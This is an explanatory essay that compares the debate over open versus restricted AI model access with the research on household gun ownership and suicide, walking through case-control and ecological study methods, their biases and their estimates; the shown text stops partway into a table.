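# Does the evidence on gun ownership and suicide tell us whether access to AI increases misuse?

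## What the comparison between guns and AI claims

Suicide is the most common cause of gun death in the United States, and public-health researchers have studied for decades whether a gun in the home makes suicide more likely. The National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005), a review by a committee of scholars, has a chapter on the question. Researchers cannot assign guns to households at random, so they compare people and places that already differ in gun ownership, and then argue about what else differs between them.

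A newer debate concerns access to capable artificial intelligence (AI). Some developers keep their models on their own servers, where they can filter requests and close accounts. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and run. The same systems that write software can also help people commit fraud or hack computers, and people who disagree about how freely to share them often compare AI to guns. *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* (2018) already contains the complaint that adults keep firearms from children but let them run any program they like.

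### The argument as people make it

David Wroe's *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (2026) opens with the American gun-rights saying that it takes a good guy with a gun to stop a bad one. Wroe, a fellow at the Australian think tank ASPI, calls this an ideological principle and cites gun-death statistics against it. In the full text, which Open Forum also published as *Balance of terror*, Wroe then imagines giving "very big guns" to all 8.3 billion people on Earth and hoping that the good ones outshoot the rest. Wroe thinks some Silicon Valley figures are proposing roughly this for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Cold War strategists struggled to find a stable balance between two nuclear powers, and Wroe doubts that billions of players would find one, or would find it before a period of serious damage. Wroe supports wide access under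 regulation and objects to release with few safeguards.

In *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?* (2026), the security writer Daniel Miessler notes that handguns are available all over the world, yet grocery stores don't stock them beside the snacks. He reasons that people want some friction between a bad impulse and the act, so popular AI models should decline to help with self-harm or an attack and should try to talk with the person instead. He concedes that other models will help anyway, and he wants open models to match the best closed ones. He argues only against making a model that will help anyone the default for billions of users.

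These two arguments rely on different parts of the gun evidence. Wroe's saying is about defence against attackers, and research on suicide has little bearing on that. The suicide research is directly relevant to Miessler's argument, which is about impulse. The National Research Council reports the common view that easy access matters most for people whose suicidal feelings would have passed.

Wroe was answering Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed of 28 July, Zuckerberg (2026) proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). Two weeks later, he gave his reasoning at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that one person with sole access to a superhuman cybersecurity system could break into almost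 anything, but if everyone had such a system, the owners of computer systems would use it to find and close the holes, leaving the world more secure than it is today. Defenders would also get more out of the same models than criminals because they would have more computing power. On this view, restrictions disarm the many people who look after small and neglected systems.

Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical weapons separately, asking laboratories to keep reducing those risks in their models and governments to control physical materials. Wroe considers this exemption significant because a strategy that fails for the most dangerous use may fail for others. The exemption doesn't necessarily defeat the argument, because defence could keep pace with attack in software and fall behind in biology. But anyone making the argument has to show the balance between attack and defence separately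 for each kind of harm.

Others share Zuckerberg's view. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, acknowledges that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but concludes that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir signed the letter, and Google and OpenAI joined within days, while Anthropic did not. Many of these firms stand to gain from open models, but commercial interest does not explain all the support for them. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked against Meta's business model, also backs open-source AI as a defence against concentrated power.

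Gun-rights advocates draw the opposite lesson from the same comparison. Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* accepts that AI is dangerous and presents the constitutional right to bear arms as a precedent for decentralizing dangerous technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports a similar slogan, that if AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have it. Its author doubts that good guys with AI will prevail but would let them try, expecting governments to clamp down after the first serious incident. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) instead compares AI to cryptography, which also consists of algorithms, runs on ordinary hardware, and both protects and harms people. It cites export controls on cryptography as a warning about poor regulation.

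### What misuse covers

Misuse here means "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*), which excludes accidents and incompetence. The relevant kinds are fraud, cyberattacks, abusive imagery (chiefly sexual images of real people without their consent, and of children), and help with biological or chemical weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers all four, but the evidence for them is uneven. Fraud with fake voices and images is growing, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and so is abusive imagery, most of whose victims are women and girls. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that the safety report also covers blackmail and extortion. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers use general-purpose AI in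 live operations, but the report's summary, reprinted by barnoldlaw (2026), does not settle whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

Concern about AI and weapons rests mainly on tests of the models. In 2025 several companies strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would give novices meaningful help with weapons. Unlike with fraud, there are hardly any actual cases for researchers to count.

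### Three claims in one comparison

Anyone who compares AI with guns may be making any of these claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others:

- Access raises harm among the people who have it.
- Restricting access lowers total harm.
- The size of the gun effect is a guide to the size of the AI effect.

Access to a gun or an AI system raises harm if the people who have it would have come to less harm without it or, in the case of AI, would have done less harm to others. *Firearm Access is a Risk Factor for Suicide*, from the Harvard campaign Means Matter, reports that every study within the United States has found access to guns to be associated with a higher risk of suicide. An association does not establish a cause, however. *The Relationship Between Firearm Availability and Suicide* judges the research consistent with a causal effect but so far unable to exclude some other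 explanations.

Restricting one means of harm may not reduce total harm, because people may substitute another. The committee therefore insisted that the policy question concerns suicide as a whole, since a fall in gun suicides alone could reflect a change of method with no lives saved. In 2005 it found that some gun laws might reduce gun suicides, but that nobody had yet shown a reduction in overall suicide in any population. Counting only frauds committed with AI, instead of all frauds, could mislead in the same way. A would-be fraudster can get the same help through several access channels, such as a given AI system, another model, web search, a book or a human expert. The relevant measure of a restriction is its marginal effect, which is the change in harm from adding or removing one channel while the others stay open.

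Miessler's case for friction requires that effect to be above zero, which is possible even if every determined person switches, as long as some others give up. Zuckerberg could accept that access makes some users more harmful and still deny that restriction lowers total harm, because defenders would lose the same tools. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many people would switch and how much defence a restriction would remove, and neither side gives figures for these.

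Restriction also costs something when it works. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and suggest weighing it with two ratios. One divides the total harm from misuse by the total value of legitimate use. The other compares how strongly a restriction cuts misuse with how strongly it cuts use. A restriction comes out ahead when

(harm from misuse ÷ value of use) × (percentage cut in misuse ÷ percentage cut in use) > 1.

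If the harm from misuse equals a tenth of the value of legitimate use, a restriction that prevents 2 percent of legitimate use must reduce the harm by more than 20 percent to be worthwhile, even after some people switch to other channels.

Neither Wroe nor Miessler outright states the claim about the size of the effect, but readers may infer it from a comparison with guns. They may then borrow a number such as the threefold increase in suicide risk in the title of Everytown's *Access to a gun triples the risk of death by suicide*. That increase depends on what people without a gun would do instead and on who owns guns to begin with. The number would carry over to AI only if AI were similar in what people without access would do instead and in who has access to begin with.

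### Why access and harm might go together

The National Research Council sorted the possible reasons for a link between guns and suicide, and each has a counterpart for AI.

Access to a gun might make a suicide attempt more likely to end in death, so that more people die even if the same people make attempts. The committee called this the instrumentality hypothesis. The equivalent for AI is that someone who would attempt a fraud or an intrusion anyway might do more damage with AI's help. Researchers call the gain uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they already have. AI can also increase total damage by speeding up attempts, even if each one is no more likely to succeed. Anderljung and Hazell describe a small 2018 experiment in which an automated system sent deceptive messages much faster than a human operator could, and recipients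 clicked at a similar rate.

Access might instead draw in people who would otherwise not have tried, which the committee called the induction hypothesis. For AI, these are people with little skill and a passing grudge who used to be put off by the effort and the fear of exposure. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes the safety report as saying that many tools for making harmful synthetic content are "free or low-cost, require no technical expertise, and can be used anonymously". Miessler's point about friction applies to these people. Testing for induction requires counting how many people decide to try, because measuring how well people perform after they have decided doesn't show whether access led them to try.

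The link might instead be spurious. Confounding occurs when a third factor, linked to both exposure and outcome, creates a false association between them or distorts a real one. In the committee's example, people who distrust others may be more inclined to own a gun and also more likely to die by suicide, whether or not they own one. Technical skill could similarly confound a link between AI access and misuse, since skilled people may take up new systems early and are also better able to break into computers.

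In reverse causation, a person already intends the outcome and seeks the exposure for that reason. Someone planning suicide buys a gun for that purpose, and a fraudster subscribes to a chatbot to help with a fraud already under way. Removing access from people known to be at risk can also hide a real effect. Families sometimes remove guns after a suicide attempt, which puts some of the people at highest risk in the group without guns. An AI company that closes suspicious accounts would distort a comparison in the same direction, because the people it bans would count as having no access.

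### How researchers measure the link

A cohort study follows exposed and unexposed people forward and counts outcomes in each group. If the outcome is rare, the cohort has to be very large. At the rate the committee gives, about 11 suicides per 100,000 Americans a year, a cohort of 100,000 people would have about 11 suicides a year. A case-control study starts with people who had the outcome (cases) and people who did not (controls), and compares how many in each group were exposed. An ecological study compares whole populations, such as states, countries or years, instead of individuals. Researchers doing ecological studies often lack a direct count of gun owners, so they use a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of one they can't. Some have used subscriptions to a gun magazine.

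Risk is the share of a group that has the outcome in a given period. The Council's chapter, *Firearms and Suicide*, works through an invented population of one million:

| | People | Suicides in a year | Risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun owners | 400,000 | 60 | 15 |
| Everyone else | 600,000 | 40 | 6.67 |

The risk ratio is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, here 15 ÷ 6.67, or 2.25. The risk difference, which the Council calls attributable risk, is the first risk minus the second, here 8.33 per 100,000. Case-control studies report an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who had the outcome divided by the number who did not, so the odds of suicide are 60 to 399,940 for owners and 40 to 599,960 for everyone else. Dividing the owners' odds by everyone else's gives about 2.2502, nearly identical to the risk ratio because suicide is rare.

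A researcher can estimate the odds ratio without surveying the whole million. If she compares all 100 suicides, 60 of whom owned guns, with 100 randomly chosen controls, 40 of whom owned guns, as in the population, the odds ratio is (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (40 ÷ 60), which is 2.25 again. If guns caused the entire difference, they would account for about 33 of the 60 deaths among owners. If confounding and reverse causation caused it, guns would account for none of those deaths, but the odds ratio would still be 2.25.

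A risk ratio also doesn't show how many people are affected. The chapter compares two populations. In the first, the yearly suicide risk is 0.02 with a gun and 0.01 without one. In the second, the risks are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The risk ratio is 2 in both, but if guns are the cause, removing them prevents one death a year for every 100 owners in the first population and one for every 10,000 in the second. A finding that AI access doubled some kind of fraud would be just as hard to act on until someone established how common that fraud was among people without access.

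## How to read the case-control studies of guns at home and suicide

Most studies of guns and suicide that look at individual people are case-control studies. Researchers find the suicides through a medical examiner or death certificates. They then ask a relative or friend of the person who died whether there was a gun at home, and usually ask about depression and drinking as well. Researchers call this kind of study a psychological autopsy.

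A case-control study of suicide can be small because it starts with people who have already died. Kellermann, Rivara and colleagues (1992), in *Suicide in the home in relation to gun ownership*, paired 438 people who had died by suicide with 438 neighbours. At the national suicide rate, a cohort study would have to follow about 400,000 people for ten years to see as many deaths. Epidemiologists rank case-control studies below cohort studies, but Pirkis, Nicholas and Gunnell (2019), in *The case for case–control studies in the field of suicide prevention*, defend them for outcomes as rare as suicide. They add that official registers make large cohorts affordable but don't usually record whether a person had access to the means of suicide. California keeps records of handgun sales, and Studdert (2020), in *Handgun ownership and suicide in California*, used them to follow 26.3 million adults.

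### What a sample of 200 people can show

In the invented population of one million from *Firearms and Suicide*, 60 of 400,000 gun owners and 40 of 600,000 other people died by suicide in a year, an odds ratio of 2.25. A sample of 100 suicides and 100 controls gave the same figure, although it left out nearly everyone. To see why, call the owners who died a, the owners who lived b, the non-owners who died c and the non-owners who lived d. Then

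odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (a ÷ c) ÷ (b ÷ d).

The left-hand version compares the odds of suicide with and without a gun. A researcher can't work out a ÷ b from her sample, because she chose how many living people to include. The right-hand version needs only the ratio of owners to non-owners among the dead (60 to 40) and among the living (399,940 to 599,960). Her 100 controls, split 40 to 60, have almost exactly the same ratio as the living. So would 500 controls, if 200 of them owned guns.

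The accuracy of the odds ratio therefore depends on the controls. The ratio would rise to 2.79 if 35 of the 100 controls appeared to own guns instead of 40, and fall to 1.83 if 45 did.

The sample can't show how common suicide is, since half the people in it died by suicide because the researcher chose them that way. To get from a ratio to a number of deaths she needs the overall suicide rate, which she can take from death records. Here it is 100 per million, or 10 per 100,000. Call the risk without a gun r, so that the risk with a gun is 2.25r. Forty percent of the controls own guns, so the overall rate must be

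0.4 × 2.25r + 0.6 × r = 1.5r = 10 per 100,000.

That makes r 6.67 per 100,000 and the owners' risk 15, as in the full population. The risk difference is again 8.33 per 100,000, or one death a year for every 12,000 owners if guns cause all of the difference. Few case-control studies take this step. In *The role of firearm and alcohol availability in firearm suicide*, Pear, Wintemute and colleagues (2023) weighted their Californian cases and controls so that they could report differences per 100,000 directly.

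### What the studies found

Kellermann's team studied suicides that happened at home over 32 months in Shelby County, Tennessee, and King County, Washington, and matched each person with a neighbour of the same sex, race and age range. Brent, Baugher and colleagues (1999), in *Age- and sex-related risk factors for adolescent suicide*, studied adolescent suicides in western Pennsylvania and chose controls similar in age, race, sex, county and social class. In New Zealand, Beautrais and colleagues (1996) compared people who had died by suicide with randomly chosen members of the public. Wiebe (2003), in *Homicide and Suicide Risks Associated with Firearms in the Home*, took suicides from a national US survey of 1993 deaths and controls from a 1994 national health survey.

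| Study | Suicides | Controls | Odds ratio for a gun at home (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellermann and colleagues | 438, at home only | 438 neighbours | 4.8 (2.7 to 8.5) |
| Brent and colleagues | 140 adolescents | 131 from the community | aged 16 and over: 3.0 (1.3 to 6.8); younger: 7.3 (1.3 to 40.8) |
| Beautrais and colleagues | 197, all ages | 1,028 from the general public | 1.4 (0.96 to 1.99) |
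| Wiebe | 1,959 adults | 13,535 survey respondents | 3.44 (3.06 to 3.86) |

A confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data, allowing for chance. An interval that includes 1, like the one from New Zealand, is compatible with no association.

A table in *The Accessibility of Firearms and Risk for Suicide and Homicide Victimization* (Anglemyer, Horvath and Rutherford, 2014) shows that 65 percent of the homes in Kellermann's suicide group had guns, compared with 41 percent of the control homes. If we ignore the matching of cases to controls, those shares give an odds ratio of about 2.7. The published ratio of 4.8 comes from a statistical model that also adjusts for living alone, medication, drug use, drinking and schooling. Such adjustments can lower a ratio, but they can also raise it, for instance when the other risks are more common in homes without guns.

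A gun in the home had an odds ratio of 4.8, the fifth highest of the seven risk factors in that model. Prescribed psychiatric medication had the highest, at 35.9. Doctors prescribe it to people who are already ill, so its odds ratio is no evidence that the medication caused the deaths. A sceptic can raise the same doubt about the odds ratio for guns.

Brent's study of adolescents addresses one part of that doubt. Americans under 18 can't legally buy guns, so a teenager's plan for suicide is unlikely to explain why there was a gun in the house. The study can't establish that guns matter more for younger adolescents than for older ones, despite estimates of 7.3 and 3.0, because the younger group's interval (1.3 to 40.8) contains the older group's entire interval. Later researchers re-estimated Brent's results to allow for differences between families that Brent had not measured.

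The New Zealand result is the hardest to reconcile with the others. About 24 percent of the people who died had access to a gun, compared with 18.5 percent of controls. The confidence interval for its odds ratio ends at 1.99, while Kellermann's begins at 2.7. Guns were used in 13 percent of the New Zealand suicides, compared with 47 to 73 percent in the American studies that Anglemyer's team reviewed, so an increase in gun suicides would raise the overall suicide risk less in New Zealand. *Firearms and Suicide* considers another explanation, that different kinds of families own guns in the two countries and an unmeasured family trait produces part of the association in one of them. The committee thought the studies together pointed to an odds ratio above one but not much larger than two, provided the effect is similar in both countries. Wiebe's interval, for the United States alone, is entirely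 above two.

Anglemyer and colleagues searched for every study, in any country, that compared people with and without access to a gun. They combined 14 on suicide in a meta-analysis, which computes a weighted average of their results. Thirteen were case-control studies and one was a cohort study. The pooled odds ratio was 3.24, with a confidence interval of 2.41 to 4.40. This matches the threefold increase that campaigners quote, but the separate estimates varied widely, from 1.38 in New Zealand to 10.38 for men in one American study. By a standard measure, 89 percent of that variation reflected real differences in population or method rather than chance. The spread they report implies that a new study in a comparable setting could find an odds ratio anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.8, even if it were large enough to eliminate chance.

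Controls contributed more to the disagreement between studies than cases did. Across the 11 American case-control studies that relied on interviews, 63 to 75 percent of the people who died (the cases) had access to a gun, compared with 26 to 51 percent of controls. The odds of having access therefore varied 1.8-fold among cases and 2.9-fold among controls.

### Suicides that the studies left out

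Kellermann's team excluded 238 of 803 suicides because they happened away from home. The committee objected that people probably decide on the place and the means together, so a sample of deaths at home will contain too many gun deaths, and therefore too many homes with guns. In the two counties, 58 percent of suicides at home involved a gun, compared with 46 percent of those elsewhere. The committee estimated that this inflates the odds ratio by about 20 percent, and correcting for it would reduce 4.8 to about 4. It chose assumptions favourable to the researchers, so the error may be larger.

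Later researchers mostly counted suicides wherever they happened, as Wiebe did. Anglemyer's team compared the two approaches and got a pooled odds ratio of 5.11 from two studies of deaths at home and 2.93 from the other 12. The first estimate is higher, as the committee predicted, but its confidence interval runs from 0.85 to 28.69, so the comparison only weakly supports the committee's argument.

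Even among the 565 suicides at home, Kellermann's team had complete data for only 360, which is 64 percent of the deaths they set out to study and 45 percent of all 803 suicides (the committee's chapter gives 40 percent). No one knows which way the missing data bias the odds ratio. It is too high if the families who gave incomplete answers or refused an interview had fewer guns than the others, and too low if they had more. The committee suspected that problems like this might have distorted the result more than leaving out suicides away from home did.

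The gap has been hard to close. Dempsey, Benedek and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Firearm Ownership, Use, Accessibility, and Storage Practices With Suicide Risk*, studied active-duty soldiers in the United States Army, which keeps unusually full records on its people. They still reached a relative or supervisor for only 135 of 290 eligible suicides. They checked that the soldiers they missed resembled the others in demographics and service history, and weighted the sample to match all Army suicides of the period. Both steps help if gun ownership follows rank, age and the other recorded traits, but not if families with a gun were more reluctant to talk.

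Two of the 14 studies in the meta-analysis also left out suicides by means other than guns. One, *Adolescent suicide and household access to firearms in Colorado*, compared 36 adolescents who had died by gun suicide with pupils of the same sex and age from the same schools. It found guns in 72 percent of the homes of those who died and 50 percent of the other pupils' homes. Anyone who dies by gun suicide had access to a gun from somewhere, so such a study will find a high odds ratio even if guns don't increase the total number of suicides. The two studies contributed odds ratios of 3.91 and 6.8 to the pooled estimate, both above the average.

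### What relatives know about the gun

After a gun suicide, the family learns that there was a gun, even if nobody else in the house knew about it before. Relatives of controls may not know about a gun in the house and may therefore report too few, which pushes the odds ratio up. In the Council's invented sample, the odds ratio would rise from 2.25 to 2.79 if just five out of 100 controls' relatives didn't know about a gun.

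Family members sometimes disagree about whether there is a gun in the home. *We've Got a Gun?*, which compared reports by adolescents and their parents, found substantial agreement overall. But in households with a single mother and no other adult, 64.8 percent of mothers whose sons reported a gun said there was none. Some of the sons may have been wrong, but studies of adolescent suicide that rely on parents' answers can still undercount guns, and the undercount will be larger among controls.

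One remedy is to ask the controls themselves, as Kellermann's team did in half of the control interviews. People know more about their own guns than their relatives do, so this should raise the number of guns reported among controls and lower the odds ratio. *Risk factors for suicide in Hungary*, a study in which most controls answered for themselves, concludes for this reason that its own results are probably too low. But owners may also deny having a gun. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 3,500 American adults and identified some who appeared to be doing so, many of them women living alone, according to Rutgers Health's *People Are Falsely Denying Firearm Ownership*. Such denials among living controls raise the odds ratio. They could affect Wiebe's estimate, which compared survey answers from living people with relatives' accounts of the dead.

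Dempsey's team interviewed next of kin for both the soldiers who had died by suicide and the matched controls, so the information on both groups was secondhand. Relatives reported a gun for 55 percent of the soldiers who had died and 43 percent of the controls. The odds ratio was 1.9, with an interval of 1.0 to 3.6, and was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. It is well below Kellermann's figure, as one would expect if unequal knowledge had inflated the older estimate. However, soldiers differ from the general population, and the comparison included relatives of only 61 of those who had died. The team also counted "do not know" as no, so some of the upward bias remains if relatives of controls were unsure more often.

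Asking people about guns before anyone has died keeps hindsight from affecting the answers but creates an error in the opposite direction. *Patient-Reported Firearm Access Prior to Suicide Death* (Richards, Boggs and colleagues, 2022) examined what patients of a Washington State health system had answered when clinics asked about access to guns. Of the 38 who answered and died by gun suicide within the following year, 21 had reported no access. A study that relied on those answers would count these 21 as unexposed, and its odds ratio would be too low. The researchers couldn't tell whether the patients had hidden a gun or acquired one later. If a patient bought a gun in order to die, that would be reverse causation, and an interview after the death would wrongly record the gun as ordinary exposure.

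Relatives' explanations can also distort the results. A family that has found a sufficient reason for a suicide may stop looking for others, and may be less willing to mention a mental illness if they can blame a gun. The committee called this a stopping rule. It could explain why the odds ratio in Kellermann's study rose to 32.8 among 63 people with no reported history of depression or mental illness. If some families mentioned a gun but left out an illness, that would inflate the odds ratio in this group. The estimate is also very imprecise, with an interval from 4.6 to 232.8. Anglemyer's team found the same weakness in 11 of the 14 studies, where the people interviewed knew whether they were speaking for a case or a control.

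Three studies in the meta-analysis used purchase records or military duty to determine gun access, instead of relying on people's memory in interviews. When Anglemyer's team dropped these studies, the pooled odds ratio fell only from 3.24 to 3.14, so faulty memory is unlikely to explain the whole association. But the three studies' odds ratios varied widely, from 1.9 to 6.8, and purchase records miss guns that people borrow, inherit or live with but don't own. If records miss guns equally often in both groups, the odds ratio moves towards 1. Studdert lists poor measurement of gun access among the weaknesses of the case-control studies, along with their small size and the age of their data, nearly all from the 1980s and 1990s.

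### Controls from a different population

Controls should come from the same population as the cases, and the study should be one that would have counted them as cases if they had died by suicide. Pirkis and colleagues treat this as the key requirement. If a study doesn't meet it, the odds ratio can be too high or too low, depending on whether the controls own fewer or more guns than the people they are supposed to represent.

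Brent's research group used different controls in its Pennsylvania studies, which gives some idea of how the choice of controls affects the results. In 1988 and 1991 it compared adolescents who had died by suicide with hospital inpatients, many of whom had attempted suicide, and found guns in 34 and 37 percent of the inpatients' homes. In 1993 it used adolescents from the community, and 51 percent of their homes had guns. The share among those who had died stayed between 72 and 75 percent. The unadjusted odds ratios implied by these shares are 5.6, 4.4 and 3.0. Families of a suicidal teenager sometimes remove guns, so the inpatients' homes probably had fewer guns than homes in the general population, which pushes the unadjusted ratio up. The published ratios of 2.7, 2.1 and 4.4 rank the studies differently because the studies adjusted for different things. Brent's 1999 study also used community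 controls.

Other researchers use controls who died of something else, often in accidents, so that they can interview bereaved relatives of both groups. This solves part of the recall problem but makes for a worse sample. People who die early resemble each other in many ways. Pirkis and colleagues cite a study in Colombia that found no difference in unemployment between people who had died by suicide and people who had died by accident, although studies with living controls find a considerable difference. Some deaths recorded as accidents are also likely to be suicides. When clinicians in England reviewed 240 deaths that coroners had attributed to accident or misadventure, they judged 131 of them likely suicides. Both problems shrink the odds ratio for any risk factor the two groups share.

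A Californian study, *Association of medical conditions and firearm suicide among legal handgun purchasers*, measured how much the choice of controls matters. Its controls were handgun buyers who had died in car crashes. Correcting for how they differed from other buyers strengthened the associations between illness and suicide, most of all for drug and alcohol problems, which are common among people who die in crashes. For guns at home, the direction of the bias is less certain, because it depends on whether people who die in crashes or of disease own more guns than their neighbours. Researchers still use such controls. *Firearm Storage and Firearm Suicide*, which analyses interviews about deaths in 1993, lists them among its limitations.

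Living controls have to agree to take part, and many refuse. Bereaved families are often willing to talk in the hope of sparing others the same loss, but controls have less reason to. In one British study of suicide among people under 35, only 64 of 286 potential controls agreed to participate and name someone who could speak about them. People who agree to take part in research tend to be better educated and better off. The odds ratio comes out too high if they also own fewer guns than the general population, and too low if they own more. Wiebe used a national survey, and Dempsey a representative sample of soldiers, to try to find controls who represent the whole population. But Wiebe couldn't adjust for history of mental illness because the combined data didn't include it. Five of the 14 studies in the meta-analysis have a similar gap.

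### How much the faults matter for policy

Anglemyer's team rated every study for risk of bias and found similar results regardless of rating. The pooled odds ratio was 3.43 for the three studies at high risk and 3.23 for the 11 at moderate or low risk. This is reassuring about faults that only some studies have. It is little help in judging faults that nearly all of them share, such as relying on relatives who know why the researcher is calling, because there is no group of studies without those faults to compare them with.

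Pooling the studies also can't settle whether guns cause the difference. *Does the Latest Study Finally Show That Owning a Gun Makes You Less Safe?*, the libertarian magazine Reason's response to the meta-analysis, argued that reverse causation or confounding could still explain the association. That is a fair objection to any average of these studies, because averaging 14 confounded results makes the estimate more precise without removing the confounding. Brent's findings weaken the argument that people buy guns in order to kill themselves, but families with guns may still differ from other families in other ways.

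If we assume that guns cause the whole difference, we can use the Council's formula to see which of these disputes matter most. We also assume a suicide rate of 11 per 100,000 and that 37 percent of people live with a gun, in line with the American household surveys that Anglemyer's team cites. Kellermann's odds ratio of 4.8 then implies 17.4 additional suicides a year per 100,000 people living with a gun. Correcting the ratio to 4 to account for suicides away from home reduces that to 15.6, and the pooled ratio of 3.24 gives 13.5. If the New Zealand ratio of 1.4 held in the United States, the figure would be 3.8. Restricting the study to deaths at home, the fault for which critics have a number, therefore changes the answer by only about a tenth. Moving from the pooled ratio to the New Zealand one changes it more than threefold, from one additional suicide a year for every 7,400 people living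 with a gun to one for every 26,000.

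## How to read comparisons of states, countries and years

Ecological studies avoid some of the problems of interviewing relatives. Death records count almost every suicide, wherever it happened, and surveys ask living people about the guns in their own homes, so researchers don't have to choose controls or depend on a family's memory after a death. People who buy a gun in order to die hardly affect the comparison, because they are too few to change how common guns are in a state. *Firearms and Suicides in US States* (Briggs and Tabarrok, 2013) calculates that even if every gun suicide in 2009 had involved a newly bought gun, those guns would have been about 0.2 percent of the new guns that entered the American market that year. But researchers can't tell from these comparisons whether the people who died were the people with guns.

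### What the comparisons find

*Association of rates of household handgun ownership* (Hemenway and Miller, 2002) compared the Census Bureau's nine regions of the United States from 1988 to 1997. Suicide rates are per 100,000 people a year.

| Region | Households with a handgun (%) | Gun suicides | Other suicides | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic | 11.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Northeast | 14.1 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 9.7 |
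| West North Central | 19.2 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| East North Central | 19.5 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| Pacific | 22.5 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 12.6 |
| Mountain | 26.4 | 11.6 | 6.4 | 18.0 |
| South Atlantic | 27.3 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 13.1 |
| West South Central | 30.7 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 12.7 |
| East South Central | 38.3 | 9.8 | 3.1 | 12.9 |

Handgun ownership has a correlation of 0.83 with gun suicide and 0.59 with total suicide. (A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that they show no linear relationship.) The correlation with total suicide is lower because suicides by other means are less common where handguns are more common. In a straight-line fit to the table, each additional ten percentage points of handgun ownership goes with 2.5 more gun suicides per 100,000 people, 0.7 fewer suicides by other means, and 1.8 more suicides in total.

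Matthew Miller and colleagues at Harvard found the same pattern across the fifty states in 2002. *Firearms and Suicide* reports that in their results, higher gun ownership went with more suicide overall (rate ratio 1.14, range 1.01 to 1.24) and less suicide by means other than guns (0.87, range 0.77 to 0.97). They had not adjusted for other differences between the states. Another analysis of the nine regions found an association among people aged 15 to 24 and among the elderly, but none among those aged 25 to 44.

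The link between gun ownership and total suicide is weaker outside the United States. Between 1985 and 1987, Seattle had more guns and more gun suicides than Vancouver, Canada, but fewer suicides by other means. Its overall suicide rate was 0.97 times Vancouver's, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.09. Briggs and Tabarrok point out that Seattle had more suicides only among people aged 15 to 24.

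In a 2001 comparison of countries, the criminologist Martin Killias found that gun ownership correlated closely with the share of suicides that involved a gun. Its correlation with the overall suicide rate was 0.25, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong 27 percent of the time. *Prevention of Firearm Suicide in the United States* (Mann and Michel, 2016) reports that an earlier comparison by Killias, of 14 countries, found a correlation of 0.52 with overall suicide. The 2001 figures imply a sample of about 21 countries, which is too few to tell a moderate association from none. The confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.6, which includes the earlier result, so the two don't really conflict.

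Comparisons over time also disagree. Clarke and Jones compared American opinion polls on gun ownership with suicide rates from 1959 to 1984. When more households owned handguns, a larger share of suicides involved a gun, but the overall suicide rate was no higher. Mann and Michel looked at much of the same period. Annual suicides rose by 8,573 between 1959 and 1979, and they attribute most of that increase to gun suicides, which rose by 7,107. When a comparison follows only one country, anything else that changed in those decades could have affected the suicide rate. For example, household gun ownership in the United States declined gradually from 2000 to 2009 while suicide rose slightly, but few people would conclude that guns had been preventing suicide.

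Following many states at once is better, because a statistical model can give each state its own baseline (a fixed effect) and measure only changes from it. The economist Mark Duggan did this, using two decades of sales figures for a gun magazine to estimate gun ownership. He found no association between ownership and total suicide, but he also found none with gun suicide. Nearly every other kind of comparison finds a strong association between ownership and gun suicide, so ownership probably changed too little for his method to detect one. Hemenway and Miller averaged ten years of survey answers because a change from one year to the next is as likely to be survey error as a real change. Briggs and Tabarrok left out state fixed effects because ownership barely changed during their study.

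The result was clearer over a longer decline in ownership, between 1981 and 2002, when the share of American households with a gun fell from about 46 to 36 percent. Miller's group found that for every 10 percent decline in ownership, gun suicide fell by 4.2 percent and total suicide by 2.5 percent. Guns accounted for about 60 percent of suicides in the 1990s, so a 4.2 percent fall in gun suicide would by itself reduce total suicide by about 2.5 percent. The fall in total suicide is therefore what we would expect if hardly anyone had switched to another method.

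That study came out in 2006, a year after the National Research Council's report. The council's committee had concluded that ecological studies firmly establish a link between gun ownership and gun suicide, but it considered the link with total suicide modest and inconsistent, and its cause unclear. It also doubted that such studies could settle the matter, for reasons that apply whether or not a study finds a link.

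### How regional averages hide individuals

An ecological study can produce an estimate of owners' risk without observing a single owner. In any region,

suicide rate = (share with guns × risk with a gun) + (share without guns × risk without a gun).

If the risk with a gun and the risk without one are each the same in every region, the regional rates lie on a straight line when plotted against gun ownership. The height of the line at 0 percent ownership is the risk without a gun, and its height at 100 percent is the risk with one. For the nine regions in the table, those heights are about 8.1 and 26.2 per 100,000, which implies a risk ratio of 3.2. The pooled odds ratio from the studies of individuals was 3.24.

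The calculation fails if people without guns have a higher risk in one region than in another, even though the agreement looks impressive. Two invented pairs of regions show how badly it can fail.

| | Share with guns | Risk without a gun | Risk with a gun | Suicide rate | Risk ratio implied by the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
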